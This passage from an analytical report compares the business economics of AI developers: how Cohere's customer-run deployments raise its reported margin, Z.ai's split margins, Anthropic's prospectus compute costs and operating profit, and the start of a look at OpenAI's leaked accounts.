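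Cohere was most likely counting organisations that use North. In May 2025 it was still testing North with a limited group, which included the Royal Bank of Canada and LG, and the general launch followed that summer. It would not be surprising for a new product to grow from 15 organisations that autumn to 300 a year later. If so, the 20-fold rise would mostly reflect North's first year on sale. It would not show how many customers Cohere had gained overall, because a bank that already paid for Command and then adopted North would count as new.

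Cohere might instead have counted only contracts above a minimum size, but that explanation fits the figures less well. A high minimum is hard to reconcile with 300 customers averaging at most $1.3 million each. A low minimum would mean that only 15 organisations met it in 2025 and that they supplied nearly all of the $150 million in ARR. Losing one of them could then have cut ARR by about $10 million, or nearly 7%.

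## How customer-run deployment keeps Cohere's costs low

Cohere attributed its margin partly to customers running much of its software themselves. The company wrote in the February memo that it earns most of its revenue from software, CNBC reported. Cohere said it doesn't have to spend heavily on infrastructure because customers can use their own machines or a managed cloud service, which lets it invest "more aggressively" in research and in winning customers. How much Cohere saves depends on how each customer deploys the software.

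### One contract, five ways to deliver it

A bank might use Command A+, which Cohere released in May 2026 as its most powerful language model, to let staff ask questions about internal documents. The model needs at least two Nvidia H100 chips or one newer B200.

If a bank runs Cohere's model in its own data centre, the bank buys the chips and pays for the electricity. Its staff work perhaps 50 of the week's 168 hours, so the chips sit idle about 70% of the time unless the bank finds overnight work for them. Cohere does not pay for that idle time, and its cost of revenue is mostly the pay of the engineers who install and support the system.

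The bank could instead run the model in its own account with a cloud provider such as Amazon. The provider buys the chips and the bank rents them, so Cohere's costs hardly change. The bank still pays for idle hours, though it can give up a rented machine more easily than it can sell a server.

When a cloud provider runs Cohere's model as a service through its marketplace and charges by the amount of text, the provider owns the chips and bears the cost of idle capacity, which it can spread over many customers. Cohere receives a share of the price and has few costs of its own. Whether the provider's cut also appears in Cohere's accounts depends on whether it reports revenue gross or net.

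With Model Vault, Cohere supplies machines that no other customer uses and, according to its *Standard Vault Overview*, handles maintenance, updates and scaling. Its contracts can still make the customer pay for much of the time the machines sit idle. Cohere's *Standard Vault Pricing* lists the smallest machine for its Embed search model at $4 an hour or $25,000 a year. A full year at the hourly rate would cost about $35,000, so the yearly commitment saves 29%, but the customer pays for every hour, used or not. The commitment is cheaper only for a customer that needs the machine more than 71% of the time. Customers can also pause a model to save money, which leaves Cohere to find another use for the chips.

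The last option is Cohere's own interface, where the bank sends requests to shared servers and pays per token (a word or part of a word). Cohere must keep enough chips ready for the busiest hour, and it earns nothing from those that sit idle when traffic is low. The expense of all this computing is a cost of revenue.

| Delivery | Who buys the chips | Who pays for idle capacity | Cohere's main delivery costs |
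|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's hardware | Customer | Customer | Installation and support |
| Customer's cloud account | Cloud provider, which rents them to the customer | Customer | Installation and support |
| Cloud marketplace, priced by use | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Some support, possibly the provider's cut |
| Model Vault | Cohere, or a provider it rents from | Customer for committed hours, otherwise Cohere | Chips, operation and support |
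| Cohere's interface | Cohere, or a provider it rents from | Cohere | Chips, operation and support |

Hosting can also earn a high margin. Cohere lists Command A+ on Model Vault at $57.50 an hour. If one installation occupies two H100s and Cohere rents them for an assumed $3 an hour each, the chips cost $6 an hour, about 10% of what the customer pays. Even if the bank paused the model outside its 50 working hours a week and Cohere had no other use for the chips, they would cost about $20 per paid hour, leaving 65% of the price before staff costs.

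The real margin is probably lower, because Cohere may use more than the minimum number of chips to speed up responses, and large customers negotiate discounts. The list price also doesn't seem to be based on hardware needs, since Cohere charges the same $57.50 for North Mini Code, a programming model with about a seventh as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) as Command A+.

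### The same budget with and without the hardware

Suppose the bank has $1 million a year to spend in total, the computing it needs costs $500,000 whether the bank or Cohere buys it, and Cohere's support staff cost $100,000.

| | Cohere hosts the model | The bank runs the model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bank's total spending | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Bank's own spending on computing | $0 | $500,000 |
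| Cohere's revenue | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Cohere's spending on computing | $500,000 | $0 |
| Cohere's spending on support | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cohere's gross profit | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Cohere's gross margin | 40% | 80% |

Cohere's revenue halves and its margin doubles, but its gross profit stays at $400,000. The bank gets the same service for the same money, and the model is no cheaper to run. The margin rises because half the bank's budget no longer passes through Cohere's accounts.

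Customer-run deployment could even reduce Cohere's gross profit. A host can share chips among customers who are busy at different times, while a bank with its own machines has to buy enough for its own peak. If sharing cut the computing bill to $300,000, Cohere would earn $600,000 from hosting the model, at a margin of 60%. It would still report the higher percentage, 80%, on the arrangement that earned it $200,000 less. (Customers with strict rules about their data may refuse shared servers altogether, in which case the $600,000 was never on offer.)

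Cohere does need less cash up front, though, and it doesn't get stuck with chips if the bank leaves. A small company might sensibly accept less gross profit in return. But the higher margin alone isn't evidence of a more efficient business.

### How much of Cohere's revenue this covers

Cohere told Reuters in May 2025 that private deployments made up roughly 85% of its business, with margins reaching 80%, according to Wang, who also reported that Cohere had shifted its strategy towards such deployments in the third quarter of 2024. Sacra likewise estimates that they bring in about 85% of Cohere's revenue, but its estimate may well be based on Cohere's statement, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. The share could also have changed since then.

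These figures allow a rough estimate of the margin on the rest of Cohere's business. If private deployments brought in 85% of revenue at an 80% margin, they contributed 68 percentage points to the overall margin, and the other 15% of revenue needed a margin of only about 13% to reach the 70% in the memo. But "reaching 80%" may describe the best contracts rather than the average. If private deployments averaged 75%, the rest had a margin of about 42%, and if they averaged 70%, the rest had the same margin. Cohere's statements therefore fit the memo's explanation but don't prove it.

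The nearly flat margin is slight evidence against that explanation. A company that moves its business towards contracts with 80% margins should see its overall margin rise, but Cohere's rose by only a quarter of a percentage point between 2024 and 2025. Private deployments may already have made up most of its business in 2024. Or the shift may have raised the margin, but something else offset the gain, such as the cost of the engineers needed to install North at its first customers.

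The 85% also matters for comparisons with companies that host nearly everything themselves. If Cohere's private customers spent as much on computing as they paid Cohere, as the bank does in the example, they would have spent about $105 million outside Cohere's accounts in 2025, based on its estimated revenue of $123 million. If Cohere had bought that computing and resold it at cost, its revenue would have been $228 million and its gross profit still $86 million, giving it a 38% margin. The true amount could be much smaller or larger, because nobody outside those customers' companies knows what they spend on chips. But the adjustment is big enough that Cohere's 70% margin should not be compared directly with that of a developer that hosts its own models.

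According to the memo, Cohere scales its computing with demand. This is almost automatically true of customer-run deployments, because the customer buys the chips. The claim is more informative about the hosted business, where Cohere apparently adds capacity as contracts arrive instead of buying it years ahead. That is prudent as long as chips are available at short notice, but if they are scarce, Cohere may have to pay more or keep customers waiting.

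The capital-efficiency claim also does not extend to training. Cohere trained its 2025 model, Command A, on its own cluster of H100s, and the plan to expand computing capacity in Canada will take far more capital than serving customers has so far.

### Fitting a model onto two chips

Customers will run a model themselves only if they can afford the hardware. Cohere therefore has a commercial reason to keep its models small enough to fit on a machine that a bank would be willing to buy.

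The main obstacle is memory. The chips have to hold the model's parameters while it runs, and each parameter normally takes 16 bits, or two bytes. An H100 commonly has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so two have 160 GB. Cohere's Command A model has 111 billion parameters, according to its technical report, *Command A* (2025). At 16 bits each, they need 222 GB, too much for two chips. At 8 bits, they need 111 GB, which leaves about 49 GB for the computation. Cohere said the model needs two H100s or two of the older A100s.

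Much of the remaining memory holds data about the text the model is processing. For every token, each layer stores numbers that it uses to process later tokens. With long documents, these numbers can take up more memory than the bank has to spare, and Cohere used several methods to reduce the memory they need.

- Three out of every four layers look back only over a limited stretch of recent text, so their notes stop growing once that stretch is full. The fourth looks at everything. For a 100,000-token document and an assumed stretch of 4,000 tokens, four layers then store notes on 112,000 tokens altogether instead of 400,000.
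- Within a layer, several of the units that compare tokens share one set of notes. Cohere presents this, known as grouped-query attention, as a way to serve more requests on the same hardware.
- One table converts tokens into numbers at the start and numbers back into tokens at the end, where a model would otherwise need two. Command A has a large vocabulary, so the saving is considerable, and Cohere found no loss of quality.

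Cohere also trained specialist models for code, safety, document search, mathematics, languages and long texts, then merged their parameters into a single model. A bank can therefore install one model where it might otherwise have needed several.

Cohere measured Command A's speed at up to 156 tokens a second, 1.75 times as fast as OpenAI's GPT-4o and 2.4 times as fast as the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. Its quality scores in Cohere's own comparison were mixed. Command A scored 80.0% on hard mathematics problems, against 68.5% for GPT-4o and 70.2% for DeepSeek V3, but came last of the three on graduate-level science questions, with 50.8%. It roughly tied with GPT-4o on simulated customer-service tasks but trailed it, 63.8% to 72.1%, in a test of how well models use other software. These were good results for a model running on two chips, although GPT-4o was already almost a year old.

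Command A+ runs on the same two chips as Command A but needs less than a quarter of the arithmetic per token. Computation rises with the number of parameters in use, and Command A+ uses only 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters for any one token, according to Cohere. This design, a mixture of experts, divides most of the model into many small parts, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. A copy of Cohere's model description on FriendliAI says each token goes to 8 of 128 experts, plus one that handles every token.

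The design doesn't save memory, because each token may need a different set of experts, so all of them must stay in memory. At 8 bits each, 218 billion parameters need 218 GB, more than two H100s have. Cohere therefore compressed the experts' parameters to 4 bits each, which reduces the total to somewhat over 109 GB. VentureBeat reports that models that reason in many steps usually get noticeably worse under such compression, so Cohere left the more sensitive parts uncompressed.

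Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) describes the model as better than every earlier Command generation. A customer choosing between suppliers in 2026 would expect at least that, since rivals have also improved a great deal since Command A. Cohere's *North Mini Code* introduces a smaller, 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model for programming. Even at 16 bits per parameter, its weights need only 60 GB, so they would fit on one H100.

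A developer that runs its own data centres doesn't need to fit a model on two chips, because it can spread the model over as many as it likes and keep them busy with other customers' requests. Z.ai's low-cost model of August 2026, GLM-5.3-Flash, has 320 billion parameters. At 4 bits, those would fill two H100s and leave no memory for the text being processed. By designing for the customer's server room, Cohere accepts a limit on model size that its hosted rivals don't face. Better training and model design can make up for some of that, but its rivals can make the same improvements.

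### Z.ai's two margins

Cohere doesn't publish separate margins for customer-run and hosted use, but Z.ai, the Beijing developer also called Zhipu, did so when it listed its shares in Hong Kong. Z.ai is a useful comparison because private deployment brought in about 85% of its revenue in 2024 and early 2025, the same share that Cohere reported.

| Period | Revenue, million yuan | Share from customer-site deployment | Margin, customer-site | Margin, cloud | Overall margin |
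|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 57 | 95.5% | 53.6% | 76.1% | 54.6% |
| 2023 | 125 | 90.4% | 68.2% | 31.0% | 64.6% |
| 2024 | 312 | 84.5% | 66.0% | 3.4% | 56.3% |
| First half of 2025 | 191 | 84.8% | 59.1% | −0.4% | 50.0% |
| All of 2025 | 724 | 73.7% | 48.8% | 18.9% | 41.0% |
| First half of 2026 | 954 | 13.5% | about 38% | 24.6% | 26.4% |

Most of the 2026 figures come from Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The cloud margin for that period comes from 李's *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (2026). The 38% is the gross profit on non-cloud revenue, 49 million yuan, divided by that revenue, 129 million yuan. The 49 million is what remains of the 252 million yuan in total gross profit after subtracting about 203 million from cloud services.

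In every period from 2023 on, Z.ai earned a higher margin when the customer ran the model. The year 2022 was an exception, but cloud revenue was then less than 3 million yuan. In 2024 the gap was 63 percentage points. Z.ai kept two thirds of its revenue from customer sites and almost nothing from the cloud, where it paid for the computing during a price war. This is good evidence for Cohere's explanation because both margins come from the same company under the same accounting rules.

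But Z.ai's customer-site margin fell from 66.0% to 48.8% in one year. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) attributes this to the extra delivery resources Z.ai used to meet customers' needs. Labour was a large cost from the start. In 2022, delivery used up 45% of revenue, mostly for pay, even though Z.ai booked no rented computing under cost of revenue.

Z.ai's cloud margin, by contrast, rose from slightly below zero in early 2025 to 24.6% in the first half of 2026. Z.ai attributes the rise to more use, higher prices and cheaper inference. It reported that its cost per token had fallen by about 80% since the start of 2026 and its average API price had doubled. If both changes had applied in full, the cloud margin would have been above 90%. Either most of the improvement came too late to affect the half-year figures, or it applied to only part of the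 traffic. The cloud margin may therefore rise further in the second half.

Z.ai's overall margin fell from 50.0% to 26.4%, mainly because cloud services grew from 15% of revenue to 86.5%. If cloud services and customer-site work had kept their old shares of revenue, the margin would still have dropped to about 36%, because customer-site work had become less profitable.

### How far Z.ai's case carries over to Cohere

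Cohere and Z.ai sell to similar buyers. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* found that telecoms companies and other public-sector clients supplied 43% of Z.ai's customer-site revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and that public bodies preferred this arrangement for privacy reasons. Cohere's bank and ministry customers have much the same motive. Customer-site deployment should therefore raise Cohere's margin as it does Z.ai's, since a supplier that doesn't pay for chips keeps more of each dollar.

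The size of the effect is less certain. Z.ai had the same 85% share of private deployment as Cohere, but its overall margin was 50% in the first half of 2025, while Cohere reported about 70% for the year. Cohere's margin may be higher because it sells multi-year contracts and because a standard product like North should take less work per customer than Z.ai's one-off projects. Prices for business software also tend to be lower in China.

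Another possibility is that the companies count costs differently. Z.ai includes its service staff in cost of revenue, and their pay came to 38 million yuan in the first half of 2025, slightly more than the 36 million it spent on rented computing. Without that pay, Z.ai's margin would have been 70%, so the treatment of staff pay could account for the entire 20-point difference. The exact match with Cohere's figure is a coincidence, though, and doesn't show that Cohere leaves its engineers out.

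In The Information, Gomez described Cohere's gross margins as "much closer to traditional software sales" than those of bigger developers, without giving a number. Z.ai could have said the same about its margins in 2023 and 2024, but that soon stopped being true, which is a reason not to assume Cohere's 70% will last.

### What Cohere gives up

Support labour lowers the margin more on a customer-run contract than on a hosted one, because the customer-run contract brings in less revenue. If the bank in the earlier example needed $200,000 of support instead of $100,000, the margin would fall from 40% to 30% with hosting, but from 80% to 60% if the bank ran the model itself. The customer takes on some of the work as well as the chips. KGI (2026), a broker's comparison of Chinese and American developers, notes that a company running a model on its own premises needs a professional engineering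 team to maintain it, while a cloud provider handles maintenance and upgrades for its users. A bank without such a team will probably ask Cohere for help or choose a hosted service.

Updates are slower too. Cohere can replace a model on its own servers overnight, but someone has to install the new version on a customer's machines, and a bank will usually want to test it first. If the machines have no internet connection, an engineer may have to bring the files in by hand. Z.ai released six versions of its main model in about 11 months, and few banks would want to repeat their tests that often. Cohere may therefore end up supporting several old versions at once, which takes more labour, and customers on an old version may think it worse than a rival's latest model.

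Cohere's largest sacrifice may be the extra income it would otherwise earn as customers use its models more. Suppose the bank pays a fixed licence fee of $500,000 and its staff come to use the model ten times as much. The bank buys more chips, but Cohere's revenue from it stays at $500,000 until the contract is renewed. If Cohere charged per token at constant prices, that revenue would have grown tenfold. A fixed fee does protect Cohere from a customer whose heavy use costs more than it pays. Cohere may also charge by the number of users or machines, which would recover some of the growth, but its contract terms are private.

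Z.ai's growth shows how much money can be at stake in charging for use. By late August 2026, its platform was processing over 40 times as many tokens as at the start of the year, and its ten largest users were making about 99 times as many requests a day. Because Z.ai charged for use, its gross profit rose from 95 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 252 million in the first half of 2026, even as its margin halved. Yicai Global's *Zhipu's Stock Soars After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles* put the platform's annualised revenue in the spring at about 1.7 billion yuan, or roughly $240 million, the same as the ARR in Cohere's memo. By August, Z.ai's ARR had reached $1.6 billion, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). Cohere's was around $400 million a month later. How the two companies deliver their models explains only part of this gap, since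 Z.ai also had a popular programming model when demand for such models was booming. But a company with fixed licences would have earned little extra from its existing customers during that boom.

Cohere has also made it harder for itself to charge licence fees. It released Command A's parameters for non-commercial use only, so a bank needed a paid agreement to run the model. It released Command A+ under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. A bank with capable engineers can now run Cohere's best-known model on its own chips without paying Cohere. To earn money from that bank, Cohere has to sell it North, customisation, support or a place on Model Vault. North is software and could keep margins high, but Cohere needs engineers to provide support and chips to run Model Vault.

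## Anthropic's revenue and computing costs

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. It makes Claude, a family of models that people use through Anthropic's own applications or build into other software. Like Cohere, Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, and the investment firm InterCapital puts their share of its revenue at about 85%. But Anthropic charges mainly for use, which brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Subscriptions brought in the other 21%. Anthropic also pays for most of the computing itself, an expense that Cohere told its investors it had largely avoided.

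Anthropic's accounts are public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, added third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November, and priced its shares on 18 November. Auditors have checked the annual results for 2025 but not the quarterly results for 2026.

### Reports from before the listing

Until October, outsiders had only leaks and forecasts of Anthropic's finances. Press reports put its gross margin at minus 94% in 2024, meaning it spent $1.94 on delivering its services for every dollar of revenue. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) gives 2024 revenue as $386 million, so delivery would have cost about $750 million. For 2025, Anthropic reportedly expected a margin of about 40%, which was below its earlier target. At that margin, delivery costs per dollar of revenue would have fallen by more than two thirds in a year.

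InterCapital reports that Anthropic's run rate rose from about $1 billion to $9 billion over the same year. The prospectus supports the $9 billion figure. Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was $2.04 billion, or $8.2 billion annualized, and its fast growth would have made the run rate higher by the end of December. The 40% margin is harder to check.

### Seven quarters of computing costs

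Anthropic reports an expense called compute and infrastructure. Subtracting it from revenue gives the share of revenue left after all computing.

| Quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Compute and infrastructure, $ billion | Revenue left after all computing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q1 2025 | 0.376 | 0.94 | −151% |
| Q2 2025 | 0.787 | 1.39 | −77% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.382 | 2.05 | −48% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.040 | about 3.0 | about −47% |
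| Q1 2026 | 4.731 | 3.39 | 28% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.555 | 5.56 | 52% |
| Q3 2026 | 16.956 | 9.863 | 42% |

Anthropic's revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025 and $33.242 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The Fortune article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the same revenue for the second and third quarters of 2026. Sacra reports a computing expense of $18.808 billion for the nine months and also gives a figure for the third quarter.

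The other computing figures in the table are approximate because they are calculated from published ratios and growth rates. The figure for the end of 2025 is the least certain because *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), also written for Fortune, gives two different values in the same sentence. It says that Anthropic earned 67 cents per dollar of computing and that the ratio was 0.69. The share of revenue left after computing costs could be anywhere from −49% to −45%.

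Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose almost fifteenfold while its computing expense rose fourfold. This improvement doesn't show that Claude became cheaper to run, because training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand customers or a million, and so takes a smaller share of revenue as sales grow. Cheaper inference, higher sales per trained model and better use of chips that Anthropic was already paying for could all have contributed.

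### No clear gross margin

The prospectus doesn't appear to state a gross margin. Press and analyst coverage relies instead on the compute and infrastructure expense and on revenue divided by that expense, a ratio Anthropic calls compute efficiency. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, notes that the expense includes training new models as well as serving customers. None of the coverage gives separate figures for the two. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, add that the filing omits the number of tokens Anthropic processed and the cost per token, which would have helped outsiders estimate those figures.

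Anthropic's compute margin depends heavily on how much of its computing went to paying customers. The table below shows what the margin would have been at various shares.

| Share of computing used for paying customers | Compute margin, Q2 2026 | Compute margin, Q3 2026 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 86% | 83% |
| 50% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 66% | 59% |
| 100% | 52% | 42% |

Anthropic's compute margin was above 70% in the second quarter if paying customers used less than about 62% of its computing, and in the third quarter if they used less than about 52%.

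Anthropic's reported 40% gross margin for 2025 gives a rough estimate of how much of its computing spending went on delivering its product. If Anthropic achieved that margin, delivery cost 60% of its $4.585 billion revenue, or about $2.75 billion. Total computing cost about $7.4 billion that year, so at most 37% of it went on delivery. If the share were the same in the second quarter of 2026, the compute margin would be about 82%.

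That is probably too high, because revenue has since grown much faster than computing, so customers are likely using a larger share of the computing. But the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, a newsletter from The Information about the prospectus, mentions a higher margin of 85%. The share of revenue left after all computing costs never exceeded 52%, so the 85% figure must exclude at least training. If it is a compute margin for the second quarter, serving paying customers took about 31% of Anthropic's computing costs.

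Before the filing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) used data on computing to estimate a much lower gross margin, about 44% for the second quarter. That looks too low given the prospectus. Anthropic had 52% of its revenue left after paying for computing, including training, so a 44% gross margin would require support staff and other delivery costs of at least 8% of revenue, and more if any of the computing was for research. PitchBook may have counted all computing as a cost of serving customers.

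Anthropic's compute margin seems likely to be between 65% and 85% in mid-2026, so it may already match Cohere on the cost of serving customers, even though Anthropic pays for the chips.

### The same measures for Cohere

Cohere's 70% gross margin is for 2025, so the closest comparison is the 40% that Anthropic expected for that year. Both figures presumably exclude training costs. A lot of the gap could come from whether the developer or its customers buy the chips. Adding customers' assumed computing costs to Cohere's accounts, as in the earlier example, lowered its margin to 38%.

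Anthropic's 52% and 42% are stricter measures than Cohere's 70% because they also subtract training costs. If Cohere doesn't subtract those costs, doing so would bring its figure below 70%.

Including training costs would lower Cohere's 70% gross margin, but Cohere has not published those costs. The margin would fall to Anthropic's 42% if Cohere had spent 28% of its revenue on computing for training and experiments. On its estimated 2025 revenue of $123 million, that is about $34 million, enough to rent roughly 1,300 H100 chips for a year at an assumed $3 an hour each. A company that trains its own models could easily need that many.

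Anthropic's measure is more lenient in one respect, since it doesn't subtract support staff pay. Cohere's delivery costs probably include such pay, so Cohere could have spent somewhat more than $34 million before its margin fell to 42%. In the extreme case where none of its delivery costs were for computing, the limit would be about $71 million.

Cohere could well have done better than Anthropic in 2025, because Anthropic's full-year figure was about −61%. Cohere's figure would be below 0% only if it spent more on computing than it earned, and it would have had to spend about $200 million on computing to match Anthropic's.

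### The fall in the third quarter

Anthropic's computing costs rose by 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and by 80 cents in the third. As a result, the share of revenue left after all computing costs fell by ten percentage points.

Anthropic explained in its amended filing that it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That was about half of its computing expense for the quarter.

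Anthropic usually contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, who compare it to an airline that starts paying for leased aircraft when they arrive and must fill the seats to make a profit. In the second quarter, Anthropic seems to have filled capacity it was already paying for, as revenue rose 144% and computing expense only 64%. By the third quarter, it apparently needed more capacity than it had contracted for and had to rent it at short notice, as revenue rose 47% and computing expense 77%.

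The amended filing reportedly doesn't give the premium Anthropic paid for short-term capacity, but a premium of about 50% would explain the whole fall. If computing had taken the same share of revenue as in the second quarter, it would have cost about $8.2 billion, or $1.7 billion less than it did. For the premium to account for that difference, the $5.0 billion of short-term capacity would have had to cost $3.3 billion under long-term contracts. A 50% premium is plausible when chips are scarce. The required premium would be lower after accounting for price cuts and discounts, which Anthropic says reduced revenue by about $600 million, and higher if Anthropic had also bought short-term capacity in the second quarter.

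Anthropic has an interest in this explanation because it suggests that the margin will recover once cheaper capacity arrives. Anthropic may instead, or also, have done more training in the third quarter, which a single figure for all computing costs can't rule out. More training would lower the share of revenue left after all computing costs without making customers less profitable to serve.

Future quarters will be harder to compare with these. Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic is moving from buying cloud services to leasing equipment directly. It records cloud services as an expense when the capacity becomes available, but treats these leases more like investments and spreads their cost over time. Its computing expense could therefore change even if it used the same number of chips and paid the same amount for them.

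### Operating profit

Besides its operating profit, Anthropic publishes an adjusted version that leaves out stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions.

| Period in 2026 | Operating result, $ billion | Operating margin | Adjusted result, $ billion | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Q1 | −1.667 | −35% | about −0.6 | about −12% |
| Q2 | 0.974 | 8% | about 2.2 | 19% |
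| Q3 | −0.567 | −3% | about 2.5 | 15% |
| Nine months | −1.260 | −4% | about 4.2 | about 12.5% |

Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, its first in the quarters for which it has published figures. The adjusted dollar amounts are approximate because they come mostly from rounded margins, but Nolan confirms that adjusted profit rose slightly in the third quarter although the margin shrank.

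The third-quarter operating loss came partly from a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter. Computing took ten percentage points more of revenue, but the remaining costs took about ten points less, because revenue grew faster than spending on staff and everything else. (This assumes that the second quarter had no large donation charge of its own.)

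Leaving out the donation charge is reasonable for judging the underlying business, at least if such charges don't become regular. Stock-based pay should be counted, because without it Anthropic would have to pay its researchers in cash, and existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company. The 8% is therefore a better guide than the adjusted 15%.

The 8% is still notable because it is what remains after training, research and salaries. Cohere's 70% excludes most of those costs, and Cohere probably lost money overall in 2025, as Anthropic did.

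Anthropic's net loss looks far worse, at $104.0 billion for the nine months, but it is a poor measure of whether selling Claude is profitable. About $94.3 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar contracts, which are mostly loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed became worth more, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same period.

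### Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers. Lorica estimates that these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. Strauss and O'Reilly put the share at more than 40% for the nine months.

Anthropic uses gross reporting for these sales, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and reportedly counts the partners' share as a marketing expense. As in the earlier $100 example, this raises both its revenue and its gross margin.

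The prospectus doesn't disclose how much Anthropic pays each partner. The best available estimate, from a source who spoke to Axios, is that net reporting would lower revenue by 6 to 10%. If 48% of sales go through partners, the partners keep roughly 13 to 21% of the price of those sales. The table below uses 8%, the middle of the Axios range.

| | Q2 2026, gross | Q2 2026, net | Q3 2026, gross | Q3 2026, net |
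|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue, $ billion | 11.56 | 10.63 | 16.96 | 15.60 |
| Compute and infrastructure, $ billion | 5.56 | 5.56 | 9.86 | 9.86 |
| Revenue left after all computing | 52% | 48% | 42% | 37% |

Operating profit in dollars is the same under gross or net reporting, because net reporting lowers revenue and marketing expense by the same amount. Net reporting would reduce the share of revenue left after all computing costs by four or five percentage points, which doesn't change the overall picture. The difference would matter more in a close comparison with a company that reports net revenue.

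The same three companies also sell computing to Anthropic, which creates a harder problem. If a partner charged Anthropic $10 million less for chips and kept $10 million more from sales of Claude, neither company would be better or worse off. But Anthropic's computing expense would fall and its marketing expense would rise, so its margin after computing would improve. There is no sign that Anthropic has made such a deal, but outsiders would have trouble spotting one while the payments in each direction remain undisclosed. That is one reason Strauss and O'Reilly want the regulator to ask for them.

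### Growth compared with Cohere's

Anthropic grew faster than Cohere in 2025 despite starting from a much larger base.

| | Anthropic, run rate | Cohere, ARR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start of 2025 | about $1 billion | about $62 million |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | $240 million |
| Multiple | 9 | 3.9 |
| Average growth per quarter | 73% | 40% |
| Amount added | about $8 billion | about $178 million |

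Cohere's starting figure is Asplund's estimate. The alternative figures of $50 million and $70 million would give growth multiples of 4.8 and 3.4, still far below Anthropic's. Even the growth Cohere claimed in its memo, just over 50% a quarter, would have been slower than Anthropic's. Anthropic was about 16 times Cohere's size at the start of the year and about 38 times at the end.

The gap has widened since. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October 2026, almost nine times its level at the end of 2025. Cohere's ARR rose to roughly $400 million by the end of September, about 1.7 times its level at the end of 2025.

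Cohere's ARR consists largely of contracts, some lasting several years, whereas Anthropic's run rate mostly reflects customers' recent usage. Lorica points out that many of Anthropic's large customers can cut their spending without waiting for a contract to end. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, about two months' worth at the October run rate. Cohere's revenue is therefore probably more secure per dollar, but Anthropic would still be about 20 times Cohere's size if it lost 90% of its run rate.

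## OpenAI's revenue and its conflicting margins

OpenAI also had a 70% margin in 2025 by one measure, but its margin was 33% or 43% by two others. All three figures can be right, because most ChatGPT users pay nothing and the measures differ in how they treat the cost of serving them.

OpenAI has not published its accounts. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to Reuters (Dey, 2026, *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports*). It has since postponed the listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Outsiders therefore depend on leaks and on documents OpenAI has shared with investors.

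| Measure | Period | Margin | Origin |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Compute margin | January 2024 | about 35% | Internal figures, via The Information |
| Compute margin | End of 2024 | 52% | Same |
| Compute margin | October 2025 | about 70% | Same |
| Adjusted gross margin | 2024 | 40% | Investor forecasts, via The Information |
| Adjusted gross margin | 2025, as forecast | 46% | Same |
| Adjusted gross margin | 2025, actual | 33% | Same |
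| Gross margin | 2024 | 28% | Calculated from leaked accounts |
| Gross margin | 2025 | 43% | Calculated from leaked accounts |
| Gross margin | First quarter of 2026 | 39% | Shareholder documents, via The Information |

The compute margin accounts only for the cost of running models for paying users. Bergen (2025) notes in *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* that the margin combines corporate and consumer products, so despite the headline, it doesn't show OpenAI's margin on business customers alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* attributes the rise to cheaper rented computing, more efficient models and a more expensive subscription.

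The 33%, 40% and 46% figures come from Muppidi's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Are Missing Their Own Margin Forecasts* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* calls this measure an adjusted gross margin but doesn't list the adjustments.

### The leaked accounts

On 15 June 2026, Zitron, a blogger who argues that AI is a financial bubble, published the main figures from OpenAI's accounts for 2024 and 2025.

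| | 2024, $ billion | 2025, $ billion | Multiple |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 3.5 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8 |
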